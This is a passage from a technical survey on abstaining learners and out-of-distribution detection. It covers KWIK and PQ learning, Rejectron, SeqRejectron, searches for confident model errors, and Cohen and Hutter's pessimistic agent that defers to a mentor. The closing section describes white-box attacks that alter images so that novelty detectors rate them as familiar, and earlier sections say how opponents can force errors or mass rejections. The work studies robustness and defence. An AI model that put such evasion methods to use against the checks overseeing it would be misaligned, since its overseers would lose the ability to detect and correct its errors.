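The number of questions can also be enormous. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, give an example in which exactly one string of n bits is correct, like a passcode. Until the learner has seen the correct string, it can't rule out any new string, so it may have to ask 2ⁿ − 1 times. For 20 bits, that is more than a million questions. A learner that may make one mistake needs no questions, because it can answer "wrong code" every time until its one mistake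 reveals the correct string.

Sayedi and colleagues found that allowing a learner a few mistakes generally lowers the limit on how many questions it asks. With a million hypotheses, the limit falls from 999,999 to about 1,400 if the learner may make one mistake, and to 300 if it may make two. The learner goes with the majority prediction when few hypotheses disagree with it and asks when many do, so any mistake rules out all but a few hypotheses. This works very well for a spam filter but badly for the chemical plant, because an opponent who supplies the inputs can choose when the mistake happens.

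Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, dropped the realizability assumption and let even the best hypothesis be somewhat wrong. They found that learning can then be substantially slower, even in simple problems. Taylor and colleagues pointed out that in this agnostic version, the number of labels a user has to provide may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for linear rules. They also noted that efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple hypothesis classes, such as small finite sets and linear rules in few dimensions. They suggested that a learner might instead keep one probability distribution over the answers to all possible questions. That distribution might only need to contain a good distribution as a component, but exact calculation would be intractable.

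### Using the test batch

A KWIK learner gets its certainty by asking questions. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, showed that a learner can manage without them if it sees a batch of test inputs, unlabeled, before it decides where to abstain. They called this PQ learning, after the training distribution P and the test distribution Q, which can be anything. The learner receives n labeled examples from P and n unlabeled ones from Q. It outputs a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which it will answer, and it rejects everything outside S. It is a PQ learner if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

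(share of P that it rejects) + (share of Q that it answers wrongly) ≤ ε.

This has to hold for every P, every Q and every correct rule f in a known class C. The rule must stay the same between training and use.

The guarantee limits rejections on P, even though the system will face Q, because no learner can ensure a low rejection rate on every possible Q. If every test input is unlike anything in training, the learner should reject them all. Limiting rejections on P prevents the learner from rejecting everything, and it keeps false alarms rare on familiar inputs. It also limits rejections on Q indirectly. The share of Q that the learner rejects is at most the share of P that it rejects plus the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If the learner rejects 2% of P and the distance is 0.1, it rejects at most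 12% of Q.

The test batch is necessary because a system that fixes its rejection rule in advance will usually accept some input that it gets wrong. An opponent who finds such an input can send it repeatedly. Each copy looks familiar on its own, so the attack is visible only in the batch as a whole, which contains thousands of nearly identical inputs where the training data had one or two.

Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on eight lowercase handwritten letters and tested them on two sets, each half ordinary lowercase letters. In the natural set, the other half were capitals. In the adversarial set, the other half were copies of one misclassified example of each letter, with a tiny change to a single pixel in each copy. SelectiveNet, then a leading method for classifiers that abstain, had an error rate of 0.81% on the natural set and 76.78% on the adversarial one. Testing it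 only on the natural set would have made it look extremely safe. A simple method that trained a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, and rejected inputs that were clearly from the test set, did well on both.

Suppose a machine is faulty exactly when a sensor reading falls in some unknown interval. If the training data include faulty readings from 61 to 68, and the nearest healthy readings are 55 and 74, the interval must start between 55 and 61 and end between 68 and 74. A learner that declines to classify readings in those two gaps makes no errors.

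Suppose that all 1,000 training readings are healthy. The faulty interval could lie in any gap between neighboring readings, and rejecting every gap would reject nearly everything. The learner can instead look at 1,000 test readings, reject any gap that holds more than 20 of them, and answer "healthy" elsewhere. The faulty interval contains no training readings, so it lies within a single gap, and the learner makes at most 20 errors. If the test readings came from the same source as the training readings, the chance of a false alarm, where some gap holds more than 20 test readings, is less than one in a thousand.

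The Rejectron algorithm extends this to any class of rules with limited VC dimension. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible a class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way, and for intervals it is 2. Rejectron works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h on the labeled examples.
2. Search the class for a rival rule that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
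3. If the disagreements make up more than a share ε of the test batch, reject every input on which h and the rival differ, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and answer with h on whatever is left.

The search in step 2 is an ordinary training run. The algorithm labels the remaining test inputs with the opposite of h's predictions, adds many copies of each training example so that the rival has to classify them all correctly, and trains on the result.

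The correct rule f fits the training data, so it is one of the possible rivals. If h disagreed with f on more than a share ε of the remaining test inputs, the algorithm would not have stopped, so errors are rare. Each round removes more than a share ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds, which limits the number of rivals. Since Rejectron also never rejects a training example, it will probably reject few new inputs from P.

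The guarantee holds however the test inputs arose. The opponent may know h, the training data and the algorithm, and may replace any number of test inputs with anything. It can also work out in advance which inputs Rejectron will reject.

The error and rejection rates in the guarantee are of order √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. When the training and test distributions are the same, ordinary learning achieves an error of order d/n. Cutting the error tenfold then takes about ten times as much data, compared with about a hundred times as much when test inputs are arbitrary. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some classes no method can improve on the √(d/n) rate.

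The guarantee also limits the error rate, not the number of errors. For a class with d = 10 and a 99% chance that the guarantee holds, the formula for a batch altered by an opponent limits the error rate to about 17% when n is 10,000 and about 2% when n is a million. That allows about 1,700 errors in the smaller batch and 20,000 in the larger one. More data therefore lowers the limit on the error rate, but may give more opportunities to an opponent who needs only one success.

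Goldwasser and colleagues also examined the case without realizability, in which some rule in the class has an error rate of at most η on both the training and the test distribution. No method can then guarantee that the error and rejection rates are both below √(η/8), which is about 3.5% when η is 1%. Rejectron's own guarantee is also of order √η, so η must fall a hundredfold for the guarantee to improve tenfold. Assuming that η is small on the test distribution is a strong assumption, because an opponent can break it by sending mostly inputs that even the best rule gets wrong.

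### The cost of abstaining

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, obtained a better rate by assigning a loss of 1 to each error and a smaller fixed loss, α, to each abstention. The learner chooses its abstentions to minimize the largest total loss it could incur on the test batch if any rule that fits the training data might be the correct one. This calculation does not require knowing P or Q. The obvious alternative, abstaining wherever the training data leave the label undetermined, can mean abstaining on the whole batch even when there has been no shift.

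If an opponent replaces some of the test inputs, the average loss is at most α times the share replaced, plus a term of order d/n. This is about as good as knowing which inputs the opponent replaced and abstaining on exactly those. If α is 0.1, d is again 10, and the opponent replaces 5% of a million inputs, the average loss is at most about 0.54% of the loss from an error. Because the bound covers errors and abstentions together, it in principle allows up to 5,400 errors in the million.

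Both methods require a batch of test inputs, which a self-driving car at an unfamiliar junction doesn't have. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, studied inputs that arrive one at a time. Some come from a fixed natural distribution, but an opponent can insert any number of its own, and the learner is never told which ones were inserted. The learner sees the correct label after each round. All errors count against it, as do abstentions on natural inputs, but abstentions on inserted inputs do not.

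Suppose a learner has to find a threshold between 0 and 1. An opponent can keep sending the midpoint of the range that is still uncertain, so a learner that must answer can be wrong forever, and a KWIK learner can abstain forever. But if the learner abstains throughout the uncertain range, natural inputs soon stop landing there, because each one that does makes the range smaller, and the opponent's midpoints shrink it faster. For more complicated classes, abstaining whenever in doubt would mean abstaining too often, so the learner sometimes answers where it would learn a lot from a mistake.

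Goel and colleagues showed that a learner that knows the natural distribution has a total penalty of order d² log T over T rounds, however many inputs the opponent inserts. For a learner that doesn't know the distribution, they could prove a guarantee only for simpler classes, such as those with a VC dimension of 1, and there the penalty grows roughly with the square root of T. In either case, the opponent can make the system abstain any number of times. The model doesn't penalize those abstentions, but a hospital would need people to read every scan on which the system abstained.

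Computing time is a further obstacle. Rejectron relies on a subroutine that finds the best rule in a class for any set of labeled examples, and this is believed to take exponential time even for halfspaces, the rules that split inputs with a flat boundary. Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, found much faster PQ learners for halfspaces, decision trees and some other classes by assuming that the training inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a multidimensional bell curve. Their algorithm looks for a polynomial whose average squared value is much larger on the test inputs than under the training distribution. Nearly all the inputs that make it so large must be outliers, so the algorithm can remove them without losing many ordinary ones. The test inputs can still be arbitrary, because the assumption applies only to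 the training data, which developers have at least some control over.

Goel and colleagues also improved a more drastic approach, in which the system rejects the whole test set if it detects a shift. Earlier algorithms of this kind could reject a test set because of a tiny, harmless change. The new algorithms accept test sets with moderate shifts and still limit the error.

### Inputs that belong to no known class

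PQ learning assumes that every test input has a correct label that some rule in the class provides. A fox shown to a cat-and-dog classifier has no correct label. Researchers who study out-of-distribution detection are usually concerned with inputs like this, and they usually have no sample of them.

Fang and Li (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved that in several settings a detector can't learn this task, meaning that no amount of training data is guaranteed to bring it close to the best possible performance. One obstacle is that if unfamiliar inputs can look exactly like familiar ones, familiar data can't separate them, and if they can appear anywhere, familiar data don't determine where the boundary should go. Fang and Li also observed that some conditions behind their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, and they found conditions under which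 detection is learnable.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker, non-uniform definition of learning. A uniform guarantee requires one sample size that is enough for every case the theory allows, while a non-uniform guarantee lets the necessary sample size vary from case to case. Their results may help explain why detectors work reasonably well in practice despite the pessimistic theorems.

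The weaker definition seems adequate for natural shift, where developers can collect data until performance levels off. It is less reassuring when an opponent has some influence over which case arises, because the opponent can pick one that needs more data than the developers collected. The difference between natural and adversarial shift, which didn't matter in the PQ theorems, matters again under this definition because the sample size needed depends on the case.

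### When earlier answers change later inputs

An agent's choices affect what it sees next. The KWIK guarantee still applies because it holds for any sequence of inputs, and Li and colleagues designed it with such learners in mind. In one of their examples, an agent repeatedly crosses a small network and observes the cost of each link it uses. It starts with the middle route, which costs 13. A standard regression on those observations estimates the top route at 14, so the agent keeps taking the middle route and never learns that the top one costs 12. A KWIK learner detects that its data don't determine the cost of one link on the top route.

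Li and colleagues then have the agent assume that the unknown link is free, so that it will try the top route and find out whether it is. This is a good way to learn about road tolls, but it would be disastrous if the link might contain explosives. A more cautious agent, such as Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter's pessimistic agent, would assume the worst and leave the decision to a mentor.

PQ learning doesn't directly cover agents, because its test batch is fixed before the system starts answering. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) adapts it to an agent that imitates an expert. The agent has labeled demonstrations from a training environment, and recordings from a new environment that show the situations the expert encountered but not the expert's actions. For example, dashcam footage from a new city shows the road but not the steering commands. The agent should rarely stop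 in the training environment, and in the new one it should do about as well as the expert until it stops.

The SeqRejectron algorithm picks one policy that fits the demonstrations and a small set of other policies, called validators, that also fit them. The agent follows the first policy until a validator would act differently, then stops. The recordings help the algorithm choose validators that are likely to differ from the first policy in time. The agent encounters the same situations the expert would have until it does something the expert wouldn't have done. Stopping before that point prevents the agent's own mistakes from leading it into increasingly strange situations.

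Applying Rejectron separately at every step would need data that grows with the square of the episode length. SeqRejectron avoids this because its number of validators doesn't depend on episode length. For deterministic policies, its error rate is again of order 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. If no available policy matches the expert exactly, the error bound includes a term that grows with the square root of the mismatch, much like Rejectron's √η term.

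Goel and colleagues tested a simplified version in five simulated environments, with the expert taking over whenever the agent stopped. This closed 99.8% of the performance gap between the plain imitator and the expert when they made a pendulum 40% heavier, and 51% when they cut a two-legged walker's motor torque to 40% of normal. In both cases the agent stopped in only about 2% of episodes in the training environment. When they shoved the walker once at the start of an episode, the method closed none of the gap, because the later situations looked much like those in training. In one version of the video game Space Invaders, handing over late led to worse performance than never handing over.

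All of these shifts were natural, meaning the researchers did not design them to fool the validators. The theorem covers much worse shifts, provided the recordings come from the environment in which the agent will act. That condition fails if an opponent changes its behavior after the agent arrives. For example, if the Soviets started disguising their tanks in response to an American classifier, recordings made before the classifier was deployed would not show the disguises.

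### What the assumptions leave out

None of the guarantees for KWIK, PQ learning and their successors uses any information about who or what chose the test inputs. Within their assumptions, it makes no difference whether a shift is natural or adversarial. An opponent still has some options, however:

| Guarantee | What the learner needs | What an opponent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| KWIK | The correct rule among its hypotheses, and an answer to every question | Force the maximum number of questions |
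| Rejectron | The correct rule in a class of limited flexibility, and the test batch | Cause errors on a small share of the batch, or mass rejections |
| Fixed cost of abstaining | The same as Rejectron, and a known cost | Cause errors and abstentions up to the limit on total cost |
| Stream with inserted inputs | The correct rule in its class, and a label after every round | Force any number of abstentions |
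| SeqRejectron | A policy close to the expert's, and recordings from the new environment | Make the agent stop in nearly every episode |

Realizability is the hardest assumption to meet with a large neural network. A more flexible class of rules is more likely to include the correct one, but it also includes more incorrect rules that fit the training data but label other inputs differently. If the network can fit the training data along with any labels for the test inputs, exact Rejectron will reject almost the whole test batch. A less flexible class may not include the correct rule, in which case the guarantee fails without warning.

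The required sample sizes are also discouraging. The VC dimension of a neural network typically grows at least in proportion to its number of parameters. For a VC dimension of one million, which is small by current standards, Rejectron's formula requires about 800 billion labeled examples, and as many test inputs, to bring the guaranteed rates down to 1%. This may be too pessimistic, since large networks perform well on natural data even though calculations of this kind give no useful guarantee there either. But researchers know this from tests on natural inputs, which can't provide the same assurance about arbitrary ones.

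In practice, researchers replace the set of all rules that fit the data with a few separately trained networks. These networks may be too similar to disagree when they should. In the *Learning When to Stop* experiments, validators that were near-copies of the walker's original policy closed only 16% of the gap, compared with 51% for validators trained to disagree with it on the recordings. In an easy version of the game Freeway, where the expert took the same action in every training situation, the copies never stopped the agent.

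Progress on natural data can still help with arbitrary inputs. Better features and more varied training examples can make it more likely that some rule in the class is nearly correct, which reduces η and so the lowest error rate anyone could guarantee. Because that error rate depends on the square root of η, it falls proportionally less than η does. The improvement also has to extend to the inputs an opponent would choose.

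A planner is a difficult case even when every assumption holds. Its candidate plans could serve as the test batch, which would let Rejectron compare them with the training data as a group. But in a batch of a million plans, the 2% limit in the earlier example would still allow the system to accept up to 20,000 bad plans as good, and the planner would fail if it picked any one of them.

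## Unknown unknowns and what a fixed benchmark can sample

Learning theorists can bound a system's errors without specifying which inputs will cause them. A benchmark must consist of particular inputs that someone chose, which makes it hard to test for errors that nobody expects.

A known unknown is an input that a model gets wrong with low confidence, so the low score is a reason to check the answer. An unknown unknown is an input that the model gets wrong with high confidence and that its designers did not anticipate. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Color separates the two groups perfectly, so the classifier may learn only color and then confidently label a white dog as a cat. A system that abstains only when its confidence is low would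 still give this wrong answer.

Once a designer thinks of white dogs, she can collect pictures of them for a test. The classifier may still be confidently wrong about them, but its designers now know about the weakness and can work on it. After a benchmark's first use, its inputs therefore can't surprise the people who build detectors, even if models still get them wrong. Handwritten digits are in OpenOOD because researchers thought of them, and researchers have been improving detectors' scores on them ever since.

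### Choosing the unfamiliar inputs

Researchers can usually test ordinary accuracy by drawing more data from the source of the training data. Unfamiliar inputs are everything outside that source, and they have no natural distribution to sample from. Sampling uniformly from all possible grids of pixels doesn't help, because nearly all of them look like static. Researchers therefore have to choose which unfamiliar inputs to test, and the score depends on their choice. If a detector catches 99% of digits and 60% of foxes, it catches 95% of a test set that is 90% digits and 10% foxes, but only 64% if those proportions are reversed. Neither figure is more correct unless someone knows what inputs the detector will receive in use.

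Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) warned in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* that tests with only two datasets, one familiar and one unfamiliar, can give optimistic results. They proposed adding a third dataset so that the outliers in the final test come from a different source than those used to set up the detector. Lee and Kang found that scores became steadily less inflated as they fitted detectors on more unfamiliar datasets, but some inflation remained after they had used all the datasets they had.

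The ranking of detectors is also unstable. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) reports that the best detector changes with the kind of familiar data. It also found that an older benchmark's "unfamiliar" images included a duplicate of a familiar one. *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think* (Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues, 2026) compared seven simple detectors on 690 datasets while varying the datasets used, the detectors' settings, the metric and the random seed. Five of the seven each came first in more than 10% of the configurations. Anyone with a competitive method needed to try at most eight random configurations to find one in which it won.

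The choice of datasets and settings mattered most, and Klüttermann and colleagues recommended using at least 200 datasets. Lee and Kang's ImageNet tests had five unfamiliar datasets. The figure of 200 may not carry over to images, since the 690 datasets were tabular, but five does seem very few. The weak detectors stayed weak, however. One came first in only one of 1,016 configurations, and another never did. This fits the earlier point that natural benchmarks are more useful for ruling out poor detectors than for confirming good ones.

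A test can draw its inputs from the right source and still be too small. If a model fails on one query in a million, a test of 10,000 queries will find no failures 99% of the time, while a billion queries in use will produce about a thousand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimated how likely each test query was to produce a given bad behavior. The largest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries, which allowed forecasts for up to a thousand times as many queries as in the test. These forecasts are useful for natural use at scale, but the forecaster has to name the behavior in advance. They also apply only to more queries of the same kind, and an adversary has no reason to send those.

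### Paying people to find confident errors

Researchers can also search for errors. In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost studied classifiers that keep advertisements off web pages with hate speech or adult content. Less than 0.1% of pages contain hate speech. If a classifier correctly labels 95% of hate-speech pages and 95% of harmless pages, a random sample of 20,000 pages contains about 20 with hate speech, and the classifier misses one of them. To find that page, inspectors would also have to look through about 1,000 harmless pages that the classifier wrongly flagged. Inspecting only low-confidence pages is quicker, but it finds known unknowns.

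Attenberg and colleagues instead paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to submit pages that the classifier would get wrong. Workers earned one cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents for each error. The first version worked badly because workers waited minutes or hours to learn whether they had succeeded. When the system showed the classifier's answer immediately, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, which were easier to find. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The final version had a separate task for each type of error and paid more when the classifier was more confident in its wrong answer. Trusted judges checked the submissions.

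For comparison, inspectors examined a random sample with equal numbers of pages from each band of confidence scores. For hate speech, 9% of the sampled pages were errors, compared with 27% of the pages that workers submitted. For adult content, the figures were 16% and just over 25%. A quarter of the errors that workers found were pages that the classifier had rated harmless with 100% confidence, whereas most errors in the random sample were near misses.

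The difference in error rates is not very strong evidence by itself, because workers saw the classifier's answer before submitting and nobody counted the pages they looked at and dropped. The difference in the kind of error is more convincing. Attenberg and colleagues trained one new classifier on the workers' pages and another on the sampled pages. The first did well on other pages that workers had found, so these were not just isolated oddities, but each classifier did poorly on the other's pages. Untrained workers paid cents had found whole areas of failure that random sampling had missed, so an error rate from sampling is poor evidence about what a motivated opponent could find.

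### Searching automatically

Lakkaraju and colleagues automated part of the search. Their method needs only a model's answers and confidence scores, and a person who can correctly label a limited number of inputs. It first sorts the model's confident predictions into groups with similar features and similar confidence. Because each group's error rate is unknown at first, the method samples every group once. It then samples mostly from groups that have produced many errors, but sometimes returns to groups it has rarely tried.

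In one experiment, a classifier was trained on black dogs and on cats of other colors. A search method then looked for errors among the test images that the classifier confidently labeled as cats. The method kept sampling a group of white chihuahuas until none were left. It also sampled brown dogs often, but it soon sampled white cats less, which the classifier had seen in training. When limited to 20% of the images, the method did better than random sampling and better than checking the least confident predictions.

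The guided search also did better than two methods that picked the images farthest from the training data. Those methods amount to simple novelty detectors, and they had access to the training data, which the guided search did not. In this experiment, learning from errors already found was a better way to find confident errors than measuring how unfamiliar the images were.

The method assumes that errors cluster and that the available features can describe the clusters. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledged that otherwise no algorithm would do better than blind search. The method also searches a fixed collection of inputs, whereas the workers in *Beat the Machine* could search the whole web. If the collection contains no white dogs, white dogs remain an unknown unknown. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* later combined the two methods. An algorithm learns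 simple rules that approximate the model's confident predictions, and workers then try to find cases that break a rule.

More recent searches target language models and cover much more material. Song, Ding and colleagues (2025) searched 28.8 million Wikipedia paragraphs in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*. Their program generates questions from 40 random paragraphs, records which paragraphs led to wrong answers, retrieves similar ones and repeats the process. Eight models had an average error rate of 38% on its questions, compared with 30% on questions from an earlier automated method. Most models did well on the questions found for GPT-4o but struggled on those found for DeepSeek-V3. A test built from one model's failures may therefore be easy for another model.

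*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides its search for model failures between exploring new topics and testing small variations on questions the model has already failed. It then groups the failures and compares each group with similar questions the model answered correctly, to find where the weakness stops. Grok-4.1-fast, one of the stronger models tested, got between 35% and 47% of the generated questions wrong, depending on which benchmark supplied the starting questions. Because the questions were selected for difficulty, these rates don't measure how often the model will be wrong in ordinary use.

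Both programs look for errors of any kind, whether or not the model is confident. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of language models' wrong answers contained no hedge, so a reader who relied on hedging to spot errors would miss most of them. Hedging was somewhat informative, since hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, but it separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of only 56%.

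Researchers can reuse the errors that a search finds, as they do with adversarially filtered datasets, but the result is another fixed benchmark. Developers can train on it, and an opponent can then search the improved model for new errors.

### Whether detectors measure novelty

A detector could in principle catch an unknown unknown by detecting that the input is unfamiliar, even when the classifier is confident. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the common detectors are not built to do this. Some measure how far an input's features (the classifier's internal description of it) lie from those of the training data, and others measure how unsure the classifier is about the label. Neither kind measures whether the input came from a different source.

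In one demonstration, a classifier trained on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks was then shown dogs. A standard detector based on feature distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. Nothing in the training had required the classifier to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, so its features for dogs were much like its features for cats. No detector that uses only those features can recover a difference that they leave out.

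Detectors based on uncertainty can also confuse ambiguity with novelty. A familiar photograph that shows two kinds of object has two reasonable labels, so the classifier is unsure about it even though nothing in it is novel. These detectors separated such photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 60%. They also did no better than chance on a set of striped textures, which the classifier labeled as confidently as familiar images.

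Larger models help because they learn more features. But on a hard near-novelty test, even a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data left an error of over 5% that no feature-based detector could remove. Li and colleagues measured this error by training a classifier on the features of familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector can't do.

A natural remedy is to add an "anything else" category and train on examples of it. Li and colleagues tried this with a classifier for keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the examples. It worked only when the unfamiliar inputs resembled those examples. The classifier recognized bottles and cans as belonging to neither category, but failed on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups.

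Even an accurate model of the familiar data can score lower on a benchmark than a rule that works only for the kind of unfamiliar data the benchmark includes. Li and colleagues give an example with a single number, which could be a sensor reading. Familiar readings follow a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and unfamiliar ones follow the same curve centered on 2. An accurate model of the familiar readings flags those far from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of about 86%. A rule that flags only high readings scores 92%. If the unfamiliar readings are centered on −2 instead, the model still scores 86%, but the rule falls to 8%. The rule would score higher on a benchmark whose unfamiliar readings were all high, and an opponent who knew this would send low ones.

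A current detector's score can be useful without measuring novelty itself, provided that it usually rises with novelty. Lee and Kang's own detector, which compares an image's distance from the nearest category with the spread of its distances from all categories, has an AUROC of 89.13% on ImageNet without using any unfamiliar data. Li and colleagues accept that existing methods sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks and that pretraining on many categories generally helps. The "wrong question" criticism therefore seems too harsh for natural shift, where a correlation is often enough. It is fair for adversarial shift, because feature distance and uncertainty are only proxies, and an opponent can look for inputs on which they do not track novelty.

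### Which differences to ask about

A learner that noticed every gap in its training data could overwhelm its operators with irrelevant questions. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagines a system that learns what people value from labeled examples and asks its operators about anything the examples leave open. It spends the first week asking about wind patterns and the second asking about elevation. The programmers lose interest long before it asks whether the happy, human-shaped things need to have brains.

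All the questions are legitimate given the data. If every happy person in the examples had a brain and was standing in a light breeze, the examples don't determine whether the brain or the breeze matters. Suppose a million properties never vary in the training data and only one is important. At one question a minute, asked around the clock in random order, the learner would take almost a year on average to reach it. KWIK learning limits the number of questions, but it gives questions about wind and brains equal priority.

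Novelty detectors have a similar difficulty with false alarms. Every photograph is new in some respect, and a detector that flagged every new background would be useless. A useful detector has to ignore most differences, so its designers must decide, directly or through the training data, which ones it should flag.

Soares suggested studying how people learn concepts from very few examples, or looking for a compact criterion that picks out the important ambiguities. Another option was to use the system's own model of its operators, since a system with a good model of people could predict that they care more about brains than about breezes. The difficulty would be getting the system to use that model in the right way.

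Current language models could probably rank Soares's questions sensibly, but that ability doesn't ensure that a model will generate the question that matters. *Wrong with Confidence* includes questions that refer to something they don't include. The models' responses sometimes requested clarification. Of the 471 responses that gave an answer, only 27 stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context. An opponent can also exploit the ranking by looking for a difference that the system has learned to treat as unimportant.

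### An agent that avoids unprecedented events

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, proposed an approach that doesn't require anyone to list the important differences. Their agent considers a set of world-models, each of which predicts the observations and reward that would follow any sequence of actions. It assigns each model a probability, which it updates as it observes more. To choose a plan, it selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold, β. It then picks the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

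For example, suppose an agent is choosing between its usual route and a shortcut. The last two columns give the expected reward, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| World-model | Probability | Usual route | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shortcut is clear | 70% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| The shortcut is muddy | 20% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| The shortcut has a weak bridge | 7% | 0.6 | 0 |
| The usual route is about to flood | 3% | 0.1 | 0.9 |

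With β at 85%, the agent considers only the top two models. The shortcut's worst case is 0.8, so the agent takes it. With β at 95%, the agent also considers the model in which the bridge is weak, which lowers the shortcut's worst case to 0, so it takes its usual route. An agent that maximized average reward would take the shortcut.

Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent has a mentor, which may be a person or a policy that designers already trust. At each step, the agent randomly draws a world-model and a model of the mentor from its beliefs and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. The mentor chooses the action if that estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring falls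 toward zero.

Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event within a given class of computational complexity, a sufficiently high β makes it very probable that the agent will never cause the event, though the mentor still may. The guarantee covers unknown unknowns because designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it.

The proof uses a world-model that matches the true world exactly until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation before the event can distinguish this model from the true world. If β is high enough, the model always stays in the set the agent considers. Any plan that would cause the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either chooses another plan or defers.

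The probability that the guarantee fails is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the agent's initial probability for the model in which the event ends all reward. If w is one in a million, keeping this bound below 1% requires β above 99.999999%, so the agent may ignore less than a hundred-millionth of its total belief. More complicated events generally start with a smaller w and require an even higher β, so no single β covers every event equally well.

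The theorem covers natural, self-induced and adversarial shift, because a world-model can depend on everything that has happened so far, including other agents' responses to the agent's actions. It assumes that the true world is among the agent's models (realizability again) and that a program within the computational limits that define the class can check whether the event has happened. The mentor must also be trustworthy, because the theorem doesn't limit what the mentor does. The guarantee doesn't protect against a kind of disaster that has already happened once, and it discourages harmless new events as much as harmful ones.

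The results about matching the mentor and deferring less often hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long either takes. Cohen and Hutter also gave no tractable algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind. The agent as they defined it is tractable only when its set of world-models is very simple, and such a set is unlikely to include the true world. They hoped that approximations might preserve the results.

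## Experiments that attack novelty detectors

Cohen and Hutter's guarantee covers every source of shift, but nobody can yet run their agent on photographs. For detectors that people can run, the most direct evidence comes from experiments that test a detector on ordinary novel images, then test it again after slightly altering those images to make the detector classify them as familiar. The detector and the pictured objects stay the same, so the drop in the score comes from the alteration alone.

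### One detector, two scores

*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) ran this comparison on some of the strongest image detectors of the time. The familiar images came from CIFAR-100 and the novel ones from CIFAR-10. People score about 96% on this hard test of near novelty, and the best detector scored 97.98%.

That detector uses the Mahalanobis distance. A large neural network turns each image into a list of features, z. For each familiar category k, the detector stores the average features, μₖ. It also stores a matrix, Σ, that describes how features usually vary around those averages. The distance from an image to category k is

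(z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ),

and the unfamiliarity score is the distance to the nearest category. With only one feature, this is the squared number of standard deviations. If crabs average 10 on the feature with a standard deviation of 2, an image at 16 is three standard deviations away and scores 9. A variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the image's distance from the familiar data as a whole, so that features unusual for every category count for less.

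Fort tested two other detectors. One uses softmax confidence, the probability a classifier assigns to its top answer. The other uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to compare each image with the names of the familiar and novel categories.

Fort then altered 128 of the novel images, changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of the full brightness range. That is one step on the scale of ordinary image files, too small for people to see. This white-box attack used the detector's gradient, which gives the effect of each pixel on the score.

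| Detector | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, altered |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 97.98% | 41.33% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 97.11% | 71.84% |
| CLIP | 94.68% | below 10% |
| Softmax confidence | 94.28% | 27.48% |

An AUROC below 50% means that the detector ranks most pairs in the wrong order. At 41.33%, the detector rated an altered novel image as more familiar than a random familiar image about 59% of the time, so guessing would have worked better. In the earlier example with five images, an attack that lowered the fox's score to 0.05 and the digit's to 0.15 would leave one of the six pairs in the right order, for an AUROC of about 17%. Reversing the detector's answers wouldn't solve the problem, because the detector would then misjudge nearly all unaltered images, and an attacker could push scores the other way.

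In one of Fort's examples, the attack lowered an airplane's score from about 2,800 to about 600, below the 1,000 or so typical of a familiar image. The attack also raised the score of a familiar picture of a crab from about 1,000 to about 2,800, which would cause a false alarm.

The Mahalanobis distance had the best score on unaltered images, less than one point above its relative variant, but it scored 30 points below that variant on altered images. The sample of 128 images is small, but chance can't explain a 30-point gap.

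### What the attacker can change

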